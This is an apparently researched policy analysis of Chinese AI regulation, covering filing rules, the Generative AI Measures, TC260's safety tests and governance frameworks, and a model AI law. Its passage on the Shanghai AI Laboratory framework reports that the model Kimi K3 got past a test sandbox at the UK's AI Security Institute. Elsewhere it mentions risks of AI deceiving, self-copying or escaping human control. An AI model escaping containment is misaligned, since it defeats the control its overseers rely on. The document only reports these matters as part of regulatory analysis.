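The test's history is a better defence. Regulators took a phrase from rules on news sites and applied it to forums, recommendation feeds and synthetic media, and in 2023 to generative AI, without having to redefine it. The test also applies to the service rather than the model, so the same model can require a filing when used in a public app but not in a factory. A compute threshold would treat both uses alike.

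The 2022 rules could have stayed flexible without leaving companies to guess. The 2017 news rules promised a catalogue of technologies that companies could consult when deciding whether to carry out an assessment. A similar list of typical cases, including services that need not file, would have made the 2022 rules easier to apply without setting a numerical threshold.

The broad reading reduces uncertainty for companies but makes the test less selective. By 2024, the companies that had filed deep synthesis algorithms included logistics, healthcare and game businesses. Article 23 gives regulators factors for ranking such services by risk, but no grades have been defined, so a logistics assistant that meets the test has the same duty to file as a news feed with millions of readers.

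## The Generative AI Measures of 2023 and the tests for filing a model

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法) are China's main binding rules for chatbots, image generators and similar tools. The Library of Congress note *China* (2023) reports that the CAC published a draft for comment in April 2023 and issued the final text in July with six other central bodies. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They use the public-opinion test from the CAC's earlier rules to decide which services must file, and set no figure for training compute or parameter count.

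### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC made the rules much milder in three months. The table compares the two texts. Cai Peng's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023), from the law firm Zhong Lun, prints them side by side.

| Matter | April draft | July Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Using generative AI to offer content to the public there; other research and use excluded |
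| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every provider, before offering the service | Only services that meet the public-opinion test |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Effective measures to improve these qualities |
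| Output that breaks the rules | Filter it and retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings, suspension and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, public criticism and suspension, but no fine |

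Some of the April duties were probably impossible to meet. Language models predict likely text and sometimes get facts wrong, so no provider could have promised that everything its model generated would be true. Retraining makes a particular bad answer less likely but rarely rules it out, so the three-month deadline would have been hard to meet.

Other deletions changed less than they seem to. Regulators can still punish providers under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The deleted real-name clause only repeated a requirement of the Cybersecurity Law, which still applies.

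The final text is also stricter in a few ways. Providers must report illegal content and lawbreaking users to the authorities. If a foreign service offered in China breaks the rules, the CAC must have other bodies take technical measures against it. Any foundation models that providers use, meaning large models that companies adapt to many uses, must come from lawful sources.

Han Kun (2023) concluded that the revised text was more tolerant of immature services and put more weight on innovation, which fairly describes most of the changes. But the narrower filing duty probably matters less than its wording suggests, because lawyers read the public-opinion test broadly.

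### Why a training run triggers nothing

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A new paragraph excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public there.

The April draft had also covered only products meant for the public, but its scope included "developing" (研发) them. A company training a model for a future chatbot could not be sure whether the rules already applied. The CAC removed the word and added the exclusion. 段志超, 蔡克蒙 and 金今 (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, wrote in *平衡与发展* that this greatly reduced the burden at the development stage and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI for their own work.

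Under the Measures, a developer does not have to tell the CAC about a planned training run or report how much compute it used, however large the run. Duties begin when the public can use the service. Official answers to journalists' questions about the Measures list false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias, which gives some idea of what worried the regulators. Most of this harm happens when people use a model, though misuse of personal data can start when developers collect training data.

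Once a service is public, some duties also apply to how its model was trained. Article 7 covers the data used in pre-training and later training, and Article 8 covers the rules and training for data labelers. A developer that expects to launch a service therefore has to keep records from the start. A laboratory that opens a research model to the public after a year or two may be unable to show where all its data came from.

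Article 19 comes closest to requiring providers to disclose a model's scale. During an inspection, they must explain the source, size and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithm works. They must also give inspectors the necessary technical support, so inspectors could probably ask for the parameter count. Inspectors could then estimate training compute from the parameter count and the amount of data, but no duty in the Measures depends on that estimate.

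The Measures mention computing power (算力) only in Article 6, on promoting the technology. In that article, the government commits to encouraging the sharing and efficient use of computing resources and the use of "secure and trustworthy" chips.

Under Article 22, a company that offers generative AI through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, can be a provider. But the Measures do not define "the public", so it is uncertain whether they cover a company that supplies a few business customers. The Measures also do not mention developers who publish a model's files for anyone to download. A company that downloads the files and opens a public chatbot is a provider. The original developer seems not to be one unless it also runs a service, as many Chinese developers do.

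### Articles 3, 16 and 17

Article 3 of the final text adopts graded supervision, which the April draft did not mention, along with "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) regulation. Article 16 directs the relevant departments to write rules or guidelines for supervising services by category and level, taking account of the technology's features and its use in particular industries.

Unlike the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, Article 16 lists no grading factors, so regulators have more freedom. They could arguably treat training compute as a feature of the technology and use it to grade services without amending the Measures, though nothing in Article 16 suggests this approach.

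Article 17 requires only providers whose services meet the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The April draft had required every provider to do both before offering a service. The final wording leaves the timing to the other rules, but this gave providers little extra freedom, since the 2018 provisions already required an assessment before launch.

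The CAC has since developed a separate procedure, the filing of generative AI services (生成式人工智能服务备案), often called large-model filing. The CAC cites the Measures as its basis, although their text describes only the security assessment and the algorithm filing. The detailed requirements, including the numerical ones, come from documents that rank well below the Measures.

### The numbers in the assessment documents

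TC260 released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) on 29 February 2024. Providers filing a service should assess it against this document and submit a report. SESEC, a European project on Chinese standardisation, describes the document as a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation in 2024.

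China's standards authorities issued a revised version in April 2025 as a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. According to its introduction, the standard is mainly for services that meet the public-opinion test, and it supports the management of filing. Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud companies and Baidu helped draft both documents, as did the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who also worked on the scholars' draft AI law of 2024.

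Both documents use the same list of 31 risks, and a sample passes if it contains none of them. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five concern business misconduct such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive uses such as medical information.

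| Check | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Do not use it if more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" | Same |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items, of which 96% must pass | Same, but 4,000 for each type of data, such as text or images |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data, of which 98% must pass | Same, but 10% of each type |
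| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries | Same |
| Test questions | At least 2,000 | Same, covering every language and type of content offered |
| Model's answers | At least 1,000 questions per check, with 90% of answers passing | Same |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; of 300 or more drawn, it must refuse 95% | Same |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500; of 300 or more drawn, it may refuse at most 5% | Same |

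A provider first checks a random sample from each data source before collecting from it, then checks again afterwards. A source can be a website, a supplier or a public data set. The provider must then filter the data and test a sample of what goes into training.

To test the model, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from its own question bank. Under TC260-003, people judge one set of answers, software searches another for banned keywords, and a classifier trained to recognise the listed risks judges a third. At least 90% of the answers must pass each check. The 2025 standard combines the two automated checks into one. The question bank must cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups and at least 20 for each of the others.

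The refusal tests require a model to turn down nearly all questions that seek banned content, but also to answer questions about China's political system, culture, ethnic groups, history and national heroes. A developer therefore could not pass by making its model refuse every political question.

The two documents give these figures different weight. In TC260-003 the pass and refusal rates are requirements, while the sizes of the keyword list and question banks are recommendations. The 2025 standard keeps only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass rate for answers in its main text. The other figures in the table are in an appendix with the usual Chinese label for informative material (资料性), which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates as "for reference". A provider could in principle test its service another way, but most probably follow the appendix.

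Missing a required figure does not automatically end an application. Under TC260-003, a provider records whether the service conforms to each provision, does not conform, or falls outside it. If the service does not conform, the provider must explain why, and it can show that another measure achieves the same effect. The provider may conclude in its report that the service only partly meets the requirements. Neither document sets an overall score that guarantees a filing number, so officials decide whether to grant one.

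### What the figures leave out

None of these tests becomes stricter as models get larger. A billion-parameter model needs the same 90% on the same number of questions as a trillion-parameter model. Neither document requires providers to report training compute or includes tests of what a model can do beyond producing acceptable answers. Compliance does cost more at larger scale, since a 10% sample of a 10-trillion-token data set is a trillion tokens and larger services need more monitoring staff, but scale does not change who must comply.

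The sample sizes are also small enough for chance to matter. If a model's true pass rate were exactly 90%, about 95% of random samples of 1,000 answers would have a pass rate between 88% and 92%. A provider whose model is near the threshold could fail one test and pass another without changing the model.

A 90% pass rate also allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. This may be tolerable for biased or vulgar text, because one answer usually does limited harm and the provider can also filter the output. It would be a poor standard for instructions on making a biological weapon, because a single accurate answer could be enough. The list of 31 risks doesn't include weapons or cyberattacks by name, although "endangering national security" might cover some such answers.

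TC260-003 did mention these dangers. It directed providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to consider the risk that AI could be used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But the passage contained no test or number, and the 2025 standard omits it.

The drafters also dropped a clause requiring providers to assess the supply chain for their chips, software and computing power, particularly whether supply would be continuous and stable. The clause addressed the risk of losing access to hardware and did not limit the amount of compute.

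The tests depend heavily on the provider's honesty. The provider may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside body, and it writes the question bank from which it draws the sample. Heim and Koessler's warning that developers can choose favourable tests also applies here. To deter this, TC260-003 requires the signatures of senior managers, including the company's legal representative. CSET doubts how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, given fierce competition and rapid model releases in China.

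### A small public model and a large private one

Suppose that a phone maker trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens and offers it to customers as a general chatbot. Its training compute is about

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

This is just below the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models and about a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. In China, the phone maker would almost certainly have to file, because the chatbot is open to the public and can generate text on political and social matters.

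Now suppose that a laboratory trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens and lets only its own researchers use it. The compute is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is over 1,300 times as much compute as the phone maker used, and enough to pass California's threshold for frontier models. The laboratory does not have to file under the Measures because Article 2 excludes it. It still has to obey general laws on data and network security, and ethics review rules may apply to the research. If it later opened the model to the public as a chatbot, it would face the same 1,000 questions and 90% pass rate as the phone maker.

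This result is reasonable for harmful content, because a small model can generate a false rumour or a racist joke, and a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use doesn't spread either. But some harms don't require a public launch, such as theft of the model or misuse by an employee, and the Measures give the CAC no advance notice of models that could cause them.

Small models can be subject to additional requirements because the 2025 standard has a section on services that run on the user's own device, where limited memory usually keeps models small. Providers must install a safety module that checks output and keeps logs, send updates when the device goes online, and have users activate the service through an official channel.

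Seven phone services of this kind completed filing in July and August 2026, according to *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reported three more in September, from Honor, Xiaomi and the AI company StepFun. Neither report gives the size of the models.

### Filing a service and registering an application

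An application qualifies for registration, the lighter procedure, if it directly calls a model on file with the CAC, through an API or by other means. Otherwise, a provider that meets the public-opinion test files its own service, and the national CAC completes the filing. In both cases, the provider applies through the local CAC office.

For example, a travel company that adds a chat assistant which sends each question to a filed model run by Alibaba would register the assistant. If the company trained its own model instead, it would need to file, even if that model was much smaller than Alibaba's. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) is harder to classify, since the company is no longer just calling the filed model. A cautious company would ask the local office before launch.

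The latest figures are in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November. By 31 October, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year. Subtracting the additions gives the totals for the end of 2024.

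| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Both totals have grown quickly, but registrations have recently grown faster. In January and February 2026 there were 48 new filings and 46 new registrations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). In September and October there were 133 filings and 224 registrations. One would expect this as more companies build on existing models, though a backlog at local offices or stricter enforcement could also explain part of the rise.

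These totals are separate from the register of algorithms under the 2022 rules, and the same chatbot can appear in both. Like the algorithm counts, they do not include model sizes, so they cannot show how many of the 1,245 services would exceed a European or American threshold.

Registration depends on the underlying model being on file, which gives the CAC influence over models that companies would like to import or download. TC260-003 explicitly required a provider using another company's foundation model to choose one that was on file. The 2025 standard omits this requirement, but companies still have an incentive to choose a filed model. A company that picks an unfiled one cannot use the registration route and would presumably have to file the service itself, including evidence about training data it did not collect.

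Once an application is running, its provider must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's information page. The notice does not require the provider to disclose the model's size to users.

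## The TC260 AI Safety Governance Framework

In September 2024 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that also wrote the tests for generative AI services, proposed that China register AI systems above a certain level of computing capacity, but did not specify a threshold. The proposal is part of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks with recommended measures for developers, service providers, users and the government. TC260 has issued a new version every September since.

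### The registration sentence in version 1.0

In section 5.1 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 recommends grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, testing them according to their level of risk, and setting requirements for particular users and settings. It also calls on China to "register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems used in specific industries. Registered systems would need safety protection from design to maintenance.

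Either condition would be enough. A small model might need registering because a hospital uses it for diagnosis, and a very large general-purpose model because of its capacities. TC260 does not list the industries. Plausible candidates are government departments, operators of critical information infrastructure, and users in areas that directly affect public safety and health, since TC260 gives them special advice elsewhere.

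A regulator who wanted to apply the sentence would have to settle several points:

- the number at which the threshold lies;
- the unit, such as total operations, operations per second or a test score;
- whether a system must reach the threshold on both capacities or only one;
- which authority keeps the register, and whether it may refuse an entry;
- whether developers register before training, before release or afterwards;
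- the penalty for failing to register.

TC260's own English version uses "register", while LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* calls the procedure a "record-filing requirement" and compares it with the existing filing of large models. Filing is the heavier procedure in Chinese AI regulation, so developers should expect more work if LexisNexis' term is the right one.

The proposal would cover more than the Generative AI Measures, because TC260's framework addresses AI systems in general, not only services offered to the public. If the training-compute threshold were as low as California's, a laboratory would have to register a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP even if it kept the model for internal use.

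TC260 also published a table that matches groups of risks with governance measures. It pairs graded management with the risks of applying AI, which include cyberattacks, weapons development and systems that escape human control, but not with flaws inherent in models, such as unreliable output. This is only weak evidence that TC260 aimed the threshold at dangerous capabilities, because the risks of applying AI also include discrimination and one-sided news feeds, which have little to do with computing capacity.

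### Two ambiguous words

"Reasoning" in the English text most likely translates 推理, which Chinese engineers use for both reasoning and inference (running a trained model). A threshold for reasoning capacity would measure how well a model solves problems, while one for inference capacity would measure how much computation is available when it answers users.

The English text supports the reading "reasoning", because TC260's translators knew the word "inference" and used it in two passages about how models produce their output. But translators can misread technical terms, and engineers routinely divide computing power between training and inference, which would explain why the sentence mentions the two capacities together. The drafters were probably not thinking of today's reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, three days after the framework came out.

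"Computing capacity" is also ambiguous. The usual Chinese term, 算力, often refers to hardware power, as in the Generative AI Measures' article on sharing computing resources, whereas the European and American thresholds count the operations used to train a model. Section 5.1 therefore has at least four possible meanings.

| Possible meaning | Unit | When a developer knows it | What a high threshold would catch |
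|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | FLOP | Roughly, before training | The largest training runs |
| Power of the hardware | FLOP/s | When it commits the chips | Operators of large data centres, whatever they run |
| Compute available for inference | FLOP/s | Around launch | Popular services and large models |
| Reasoning ability | Test score | After training | The best problem-solvers, including small ones |

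Confusing total compute with computing speed can make a threshold absurdly high. In September 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gave the American reporting threshold as 10^26 operations per second instead of 10^26 operations in total. Reaching that speed would take about 320 billion Nvidia A100 chips.

A threshold for inference capacity would partly measure popularity. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, since running it takes only the forward pass. If it produces 100 billion tokens a day, it needs

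2 × 10^11 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP a day,

or an average of 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A model with 3 billion parameters would need the same capacity if it produced 33 times as many tokens. An official who saw only that figure could not tell a strong model from a busy one.

### Legal force

The framework is not binding, so companies faced no penalty for ignoring section 5.1, and it ranks below TC260's national standards. In announcing version 2.0, the CAC described it as a technical document of the committee (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as a "toolbox" that laid the groundwork for later rules. The AGORA archive lists TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) as "enacted", which could mislead a reader who does not know what TC260 is.

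Some press coverage also overstated the Chinese government's position. A Chinese-language version of the ABC News story reported that the government was considering measuring computing power to decide which AI systems needed safeguards. The reporter may have had this framework in mind, or the scholars' draft law of the same year, which, like the framework, mentions compute without giving a figure. The CAC guided TC260's work, but a recommendation in a technical document is weak evidence of a government plan.

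Still, officials can use the framework without making it law. In a state television interview about version 3.0, 文禹衡, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the framework a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against. He added that companies that follow it voluntarily may also gain their customers' trust. 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reprinted the interview.

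Some of TC260's recommendations have quickly become rules. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare the framework to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk guidance, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. In section 5.2 of version 1.0, TC260 proposed visible and hidden labels for AI-generated content. By January 2025 it had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement the framework, and some of the labelling standards were in effect by October 2025.

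The registration proposal, one paragraph earlier in the same document, has not led to a comparable rule, perhaps partly because labelling already had a legal basis. The Deep Synthesis Provisions had required labels on some synthetic content since 2023, so the standards filled in the details of an existing duty. None of the main rules in force requires companies to report their computing capacity, and the CAC could not add such a duty without a basis in higher law. It could perhaps build on Article 16 of the Generative AI Measures for public chatbots, but for private training runs it would have to find another basis or wait for a national AI law.

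### The five risk levels of version 2.0

TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. It introduced five levels of risk, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application determine the risk level.

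"Scale of application" most naturally means how widely people use a system. On this reading, a trillion-parameter model that nobody uses has no scale. If the phrase meant model size, it would also overlap with the second factor, level of intelligence. That factor is the closest to tested capability, and a drafter could measure it by test results, by how much a system does without human approval or, less directly, by training compute. SESEC and Sheehan and Singer name the factors but report no figures for them. Neither account mentions the registration threshold, so neither shows whether TC260 kept it.

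Two of the three factors resemble the content and user-number factors in the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions of 2022. Level of intelligence is new, and it is the only one that could give a high grade to a model with few users and no sensitive use.

Much depends on how TC260 combines the factors. Suppose an official scores two systems from 1 to 5 on each factor. One is a phone maker's small public chatbot, and the other is a powerful model that a laboratory keeps private. The scores below are invented.

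| System | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Highest score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Private model | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If the highest score decides, the private model is riskier. If the official adds the scores, the two systems tie, and if he multiplies them, the chatbot is riskier. A company that knew only the three factors could not work out its own level.

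According to SESEC, version 1.0 introduced only the idea of grading AI systems, whereas version 2.0 grades risks. The same model, with the same training compute, can therefore carry a low risk when it writes product descriptions and a major one when it helps to run a power grid. TC260 wants the regulators of each sector to adapt the scheme to their own field, so a bank and a hospital using the same model could face different criteria and risk levels. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

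Grading by use works less well for models that anyone can download, because two of the three factors, the model's uses and its number of users, are unknown at release, when the developer could still withhold it. TC260 pays much more attention to these models in version 2.0. It warns that defects in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can more easily train malicious models from an open one. The remedy that Sheehan and Singer quote, which they call unsatisfying, is only that assessment of such defects "should be strengthened".

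Version 2.0 also discusses catastrophic risks at greater length than version 1.0. TC260 warns that extremists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI, and recommends circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations in which people are losing control of a system. These dangers depend heavily on what a model can do and can arise even when the scale of application is tiny, since a weapons expert in a small group needs only one capable model.

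### The standard for grading applications

A national standard is meant to supply the detailed rules. Ten days after the release of version 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on classifying and grading risks. SESEC gives its title as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The word "application" again suggests that the drafters would grade a model in a particular use, not the model alone.

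To be usable, the standard would need to define the three factors and specify how to combine them and who assigns the level. If it quantified the level of intelligence, it could become the first Chinese standard to set a general capability or compute threshold. It could instead leave the choice to each sector's regulator, as TC260's approach in version 2.0 implies.

The safety requirements for generative AI took 14 months to go from technical document to national standard, even though the drafters started from a complete text. The grading standard began with only three factors and five levels, so it could well take longer. Like the generative AI standard, it could carry weight in practice even if it is formally voluntary.

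### Version 3.0 and the turn to agents

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It worked under the CAC's guidance with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC technical centre, companies and research institutes, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 attributes the revision mainly to the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks by themselves. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that AI's pace and direction may escape human prediction and control.

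Version 3.0 still grades risks, with an appendix of about three pages in the Chinese text setting out the principles, followed by nine pages on managing the risks of agents. Graded management was the first of the ten governance recommendations in version 1.0. The five governance headings in version 3.0 cover broader matters such as overall policy design, regulatory sandboxes and safety management, and none of them mentions grading or registration.

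央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report that originated with state television, says TC260 now puts more emphasis on classification, grading and matching measures to risk levels. In it, 李阳春 of the Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes an assessment system in which companies test themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. This would be stricter than the tests for generative AI services, which a provider may carry out alone. 王志伟, an official at the CAC's technical centre, acknowledges that there are still gaps in testing for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and in testing the strength of safeguards.

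A Korean commentary on the news site OhmyNews says the framework is supposed to lead to national standards, the standards to detailed rules for each industry, and those rules to each company's own grading. It also lists the recommendations for agents, which say a company should give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, have a person approve high-risk actions, and cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it. These measures depend on what an agent may do, so a small model with access to a company's bank account would need more supervision than a large one that can only draft letters.

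The commentary concludes that American policy focuses on how powerful a model is and Chinese policy on what AI does. This describes each country's main approach fairly well, but both have exceptions. Colorado regulates AI by its use in important decisions, and TC260 has proposed a capacity threshold in version 1.0 of its framework and level of intelligence as a criterion in version 2.0.

The next binding requirements will probably cover AI agents. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported in September 2026 that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. That May, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy requiring developers to improve how they detect, block and reverse improper behaviour by agents. A mandatory standard would bind every company within its scope, whatever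 the size of its models, unless the drafters add a size test.

China now requires companies to register exports of some AI technology. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce published 40 proposed additions to its list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that most of the proposals concern AI and that companies must register exports of the proposed additions while the ministry consults on them. Exports include selling a technology's ownership abroad, licensing it to a foreign company or letting a foreign company take control of it. ChinaTalk explains the requirement as a way for the government to get better data before it decides what to license. Registration above a compute threshold could serve the same purpose, by showing regulators which large models exist before they decide what to require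 of them. That would be a reason to start with a provisional threshold, but TC260 has not proposed one.

### Capability thresholds from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Another Chinese framework defines its thresholds by capability. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published their voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Developers test their models for each danger and compare the results with two limits. They should strengthen safeguards and restrict release if a model crosses the yellow line, an early warning, and suspend development or deployment if it crosses the red line.

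The laboratory's first evaluations, published the same month, found that no model had crossed a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but none were for cyberattacks. Models have improved a lot since then. The Tribune reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Testing for each danger avoids the ambiguity of "computing and reasoning capacities", because the developer knows which capability to measure. But it has the usual weaknesses of capability triggers, and companies cannot be fined for ignoring the red lines because they are voluntary.

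This approach can also rank models in the opposite order from China's binding rules. A phone maker's weak chatbot needs a filing but would probably stay below the yellow lines however many customers used it. A laboratory's strongest private model could cross a red line before anyone outside the laboratory had used it, even though it needs no filing.

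## The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model AI Law

In August 2023, when the Generative AI Measures took effect, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published a complete draft of an AI law. Unlike the Measures, the draft would require some developers to get a permit before they start work on a product. A new national AI office would decide which products need one. The draft sets no threshold for compute, parameters or users.

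Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at CASS, led the group that drafted the model law. The State Council had announced a few months earlier that it would prepare an AI law, and the group offered its text as a reference for legislators. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 appeared in August and September 2023, 2.0 in April 2024 and 3.0 in 2025.

### The negative list

Negative lists (负面清单), a familiar tool of Chinese economic policy, name the activities the government restricts and leave businesses free to enter all others. China has one for foreign investment and another for market access in general. The CASS group applied the idea to AI. Article 23 of DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a translation organised by Concordia AI, requires a permit for AI products and services on the list and filing for the rest.

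The AI office would consider how important the AI is to economic and social development. It would also consider how much harm there would be to national security, the public interest, the economic order, or the rights of people and organisations if someone attacked the AI, tampered with it, destroyed it, or illegally obtained or used it. The wording closely follows Article 21 of China's 2021 Data Security Law, which grades data in the same way.

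The test was written for data, so it suits the risks of theft and sabotage. Software that runs a power grid would rank high, and so might a laboratory's strongest private model, because a thief could do great harm with it. The test suits other dangers less well, since a hiring tool can discriminate while working as its owner intends, and a system can escape its operators' control without anyone attacking or misusing it. Article 23 gives no weights, thresholds or examples, so the office might still list such products because of their importance.

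| Matter | On the list | Off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Permit | Filing |
| Who must act | Developers and providers | Providers only |
| When | Before development or provision begins | Within 10 working days of launch |
| Time allowed for the decision | Preliminary review in 10 working days, then 45 days, with a possible 10 more | 30 working days |
| Grounds for refusal | Failure to meet the conditions for a permit | Incomplete documents |
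| Fine for ignoring the procedure | Up to 4% of the previous year's revenue | Up to 1 million yuan for refusing to correct the failure, more in serious cases |

The filing requirement in Article 44 covers far more companies than the CAC's filing rules do. It applies to every provider off the list, and Article 71 defines a provider as anyone who supplies AI commercially or offers it to the public. A firm that sells factories software for spotting faulty parts would have to file, even though it has no influence on public opinion.

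### A permit before development

Like compute thresholds, the negative list applies during development, but it imposes a heavier burden. A company that expects to cross the European threshold has to notify the Commission but can keep training. Under Article 24 of the Model AI Law, the developer of a listed product could not begin development until the AI office had approved its application, which could take about ten weeks even if the documents were complete. A national law, unlike the CAC's measures, could create such a permit.

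The conditions for a permit concern the applicant, which must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, suitable specialists, sufficient funds, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. A foreign company therefore could not apply directly for a permit to develop or provide a listed product in China.

Article 26 also requires technical documentation and a security assessment report, but does not mention training compute or the number of parameters. The security assessment report is an odd requirement for a developer who has not started building a model, because there is nothing to test. Such an applicant could assess only its plans, and an estimate of training compute would be one of the few technical details it could provide.

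A list of products also sets a less definite starting point for the permit requirement than a count of operations does. Article 71 treats designing algorithms and labelling training data as research and development, so a company might need its permit months before the main training run.

It is harder to tell whether the list would cover general-purpose models. If it included diagnostic software for hospitals, a company that turned a general model into a diagnostic tool would need a permit, but the company that trained the original model probably would not, since it had not set out to develop a listed product. The AI office could close this gap by listing general-purpose models themselves. It would then have to specify which ones, and Article 23 would not prevent it from using a compute threshold to do so.

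Permits would have a fixed term and scope. Under Article 29, a holder must apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risk. A company that updates its model monthly would have to judge each time whether the risk had changed.

Article 63 also provides no fixed sum as an alternative to the fine of 4% of revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that had earned nothing the year before could be ordered to stop but not fined under that article. California's revenue test for its heavier duties has a similar weakness.

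### Duties for foundation model developers

Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, whether or not their products are on the negative list. They must:

- manage security risks, and prevent, monitor and handle harm;
- have systems for managing the model and its data;
- set fair rules for companies that build on the model, and not abuse a dominant market position;
- help other developers and providers meet their own duties;
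- stop serving those that seriously break the law;
- set up an independent body, with mostly outside members, to supervise development, and publish a social responsibility report every year.

Several of these duties closely match Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires large internet platforms to set up an outside supervisory body, write fair rules, cut off serious offenders and publish regular social responsibility reports. Article 58 applies only to important platforms with a huge number of users and complex businesses, but the CASS group adopted the duties without this condition of scale.

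Nor does Article 71 define a foundation model. It defines AI, developers, providers and users, and stops there. Suppose a university group trains a general language model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Its training compute is about

6 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP,

roughly a seventeenth of the figure above which the European Commission regards a model as general-purpose. The group could still have to recruit an outside board and publish a yearly report. So, perhaps, could a company that only fine-tuned someone else's model, because "training and optimizing models" is also part of the definition of research and development.

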